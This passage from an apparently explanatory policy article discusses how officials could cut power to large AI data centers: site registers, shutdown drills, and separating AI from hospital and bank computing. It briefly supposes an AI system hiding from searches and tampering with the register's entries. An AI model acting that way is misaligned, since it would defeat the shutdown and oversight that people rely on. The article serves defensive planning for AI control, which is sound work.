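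The owner would face pressure to reconnect as soon as the power was cut. A 1 GW site that stayed off for a month would lose about $900 million in revenue, and its customers would complain. If the first search found nothing, the owner would have a strong case for turning the site back on, even though a search could also find nothing because the AI system had hidden well. The British amendment would require operators to fix the problem and monitor for incidents before they resumed. Under the proposal from California's experts, the state would lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and officials would have to judge when that was.

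### What people could prepare

Work done before an emergency could shorten most of the six steps. Somani and colleagues want governments to keep track of computing resources. For cutting the power, the most useful form would be a register of large AI sites that lists, for each one:

- the companies that own the building, the chips and the model, with people who answer the phone at night
- every incoming power line, gas pipe and network cable, and who can shut it off
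- the generators, batteries and stored fuel
- any hospitals, emergency services or banks that depend on the site.

Texas has already gathered some of this information in its audit of planned data centers. A register would also be useful to saboteurs, and an AI system that got into it could change the entries, so officials should restrict access and keep a paper copy. The register would not help officials find a system running on stolen or hidden machines.

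The second requirement is practice. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers train regularly for emergencies. Few businesses that use AI seem ready. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79 percent said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey concerns ordinary companies, not the operators of gigawatt campuses, but it suggests that an organization can buy an off-switch without knowing whether it works.

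A useful drill would stop the chips, including those on backup power, and time how long it took. At a 1 GW site, an hour without computing costs about $1.25 million, or roughly 0.01 percent of a year's revenue, although restarting could take several more hours. The Indian Express (2026) notes that hackers might take over a kill switch. They couldn't hijack a breaker that opens only by hand, but they could phone the site and pretend to be from the government, so the drill should also test whether staff can recognize a false order.

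People could also separate AI from essential computing. If a hospital's records and a dangerous model run in the same building on the same circuits, opening the breaker stops both. Operators could put AI chips in separate buildings with their own power supply, roughly as they already do at campuses built for AI. A hospital that uses the AI model itself would need a fallback, such as an older model elsewhere, ordinary software or paper. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model. If more services could manage without the AI for a few days, a false alarm would do less harm, so officials could act on weaker evidence.
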